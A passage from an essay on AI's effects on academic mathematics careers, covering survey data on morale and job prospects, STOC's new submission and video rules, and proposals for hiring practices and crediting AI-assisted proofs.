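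Many younger mathematicians seem to feel more like Alon. Of those who answered the survey, 77% felt less motivated to do research because of AI and 10% felt more motivated. On using AI for research, 55% disliked it and 31% liked it. Romero (2026) read these percentages off the survey's charts in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*.

Very competent mathematicians can gain access by taking jobs at AI companies. Jacob Tsimerman received the Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced the same day that he was leaving academia for OpenAI. Alon says that several first-rate mathematicians have gone to AI companies, partly for the pay and partly because "maybe this is where the action now is". Very few people can take this route, but for those who can, the choice between competence and access is rather artificial.

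Despite their training, 69.9% of survey respondents said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had gone down over the previous couple of months. Romero reports that 9% said it had gone up, and that 76% thought AI would make it harder to get a tenure-track job, while 7% thought it would make it easier. One respondent feared that the job market would become a struggle between people who can afford the most powerful models and people who can't. Unequal access to computing was also one of the three worries most widely shared between respondents who were hopeful about AI and those who were not.

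The organizers say the survey was not a rigorous scientific exercise. They circulated it through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Almost all the answers came in before OpenAI's October release, which probably did not make anyone more optimistic. AI is not the only threat to these careers. According to Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026), university finances, visa rules and falling enrolment are making jobs in theoretical computer science harder to find, and most of the hiring is at institutions with large endowments or at leading state universities.

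### Attempts to reward understanding

Mathematicians and computer scientists are now trying to make competence count for more. The organizers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, say that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them or knowing why people care about them. The organizers have changed their rules, which they would not have needed to do if training already decided who benefits.

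STOC's last two meetings each drew about 800 submissions, and the organizers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or many more without limits. Each author may now appear on at most five papers, and every paper is public and carries its authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but STOC's call for papers requires all authors to be human and to disclose any substantial use of it. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears and explains the work. STOC's video instructions allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

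Van Doorn could presumably record such a video about one of his papers right away, but Price would first have to learn how his own proof works, which is what the organizers want. A recording is a fairly weak test because nobody can interrupt with a question and an author may use AI to prepare the slides. It may also disadvantage people who understand their work but speak poorly or are not using their native language. The organizers describe the rules as experiments.

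In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) wonders whether departments are now rewarding good prompting and access to the more expensive models. He recommends a statement by a group of theory faculty, who propose that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and any number of earlier ones. They also want committees to test how well candidates understand those works, for example in a blackboard talk. Etingof and Gerovitch similarly favour talks, discussion and oral examinations over relying on papers alone.

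Limiting candidates to three papers makes volume less valuable, but a large budget still helps. A candidate with 30 AI-assisted papers can submit the best three, while a candidate with only three has to submit them all. Exempting earlier work also favours people who were established before July 2026. One survey respondent asked how a committee will know that a young mathematician is any good if AI can reproduce all of their papers. The blackboard talk is the best answer offered so far. Disclosures of AI use will help less because, as Fortnow notes, people will word them carefully once their jobs depend on them.

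The most far-reaching proposals came out of a meeting of 32 mathematicians at Harvard on 22 and 23 October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that the profession stop placing so much value on being first to prove something, especially where AI could have produced the argument with little effort. Departments should instead give credit for:

- turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics
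- asking new questions and opening new lines of research
- independent proofs and meaningful partial progress, even when AI has covered the same ground
- work on formalization and shared resources

The participants also want to preserve ways of contributing that do not require AI. If departments followed this advice, van Doorn's rewritten proofs would count for more and a laboratory's two-month head start would count for less. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) describes Tao's account of the change, which explains why this might be sensible. Journals, prizes and careers came to reward proofs when hard proofs were scarce, and solving problems was always partly a stand-in for insight. As proofs become abundant, solving a problem becomes a less reliable sign of insight.

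It is less clear who would pay for explaining AI proofs. One survey respondent suspected that enthusiasm for this work comes mainly from people with tenure, and found it hard to imagine anyone funding it on a large scale. AGMAI proposes that laboratories that release results nobody understands should help fund efforts to understand them, with established non-profit institutions deciding where the money goes. It also recommends that laboratories publish their prompts, the time and estimated cost of each result, and how many comparable problems their models failed to solve. More than 600 mathematicians answered its request for views before it settled on these recommendations.

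Capucci (2026), summarizing AGMAI's advice, says that AI laboratories would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians fair access to their frontier models. Alice Barbora Tumpach, a senior researcher affiliated with Lille University, suggests a less expensive measure in Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026). She would like every mathematical paper to state what resources its authors had, and she discloses that her own do not currently include a professional AI account. A hiring committee could then at least see whether differences between candidates' work might be due to their budgets.
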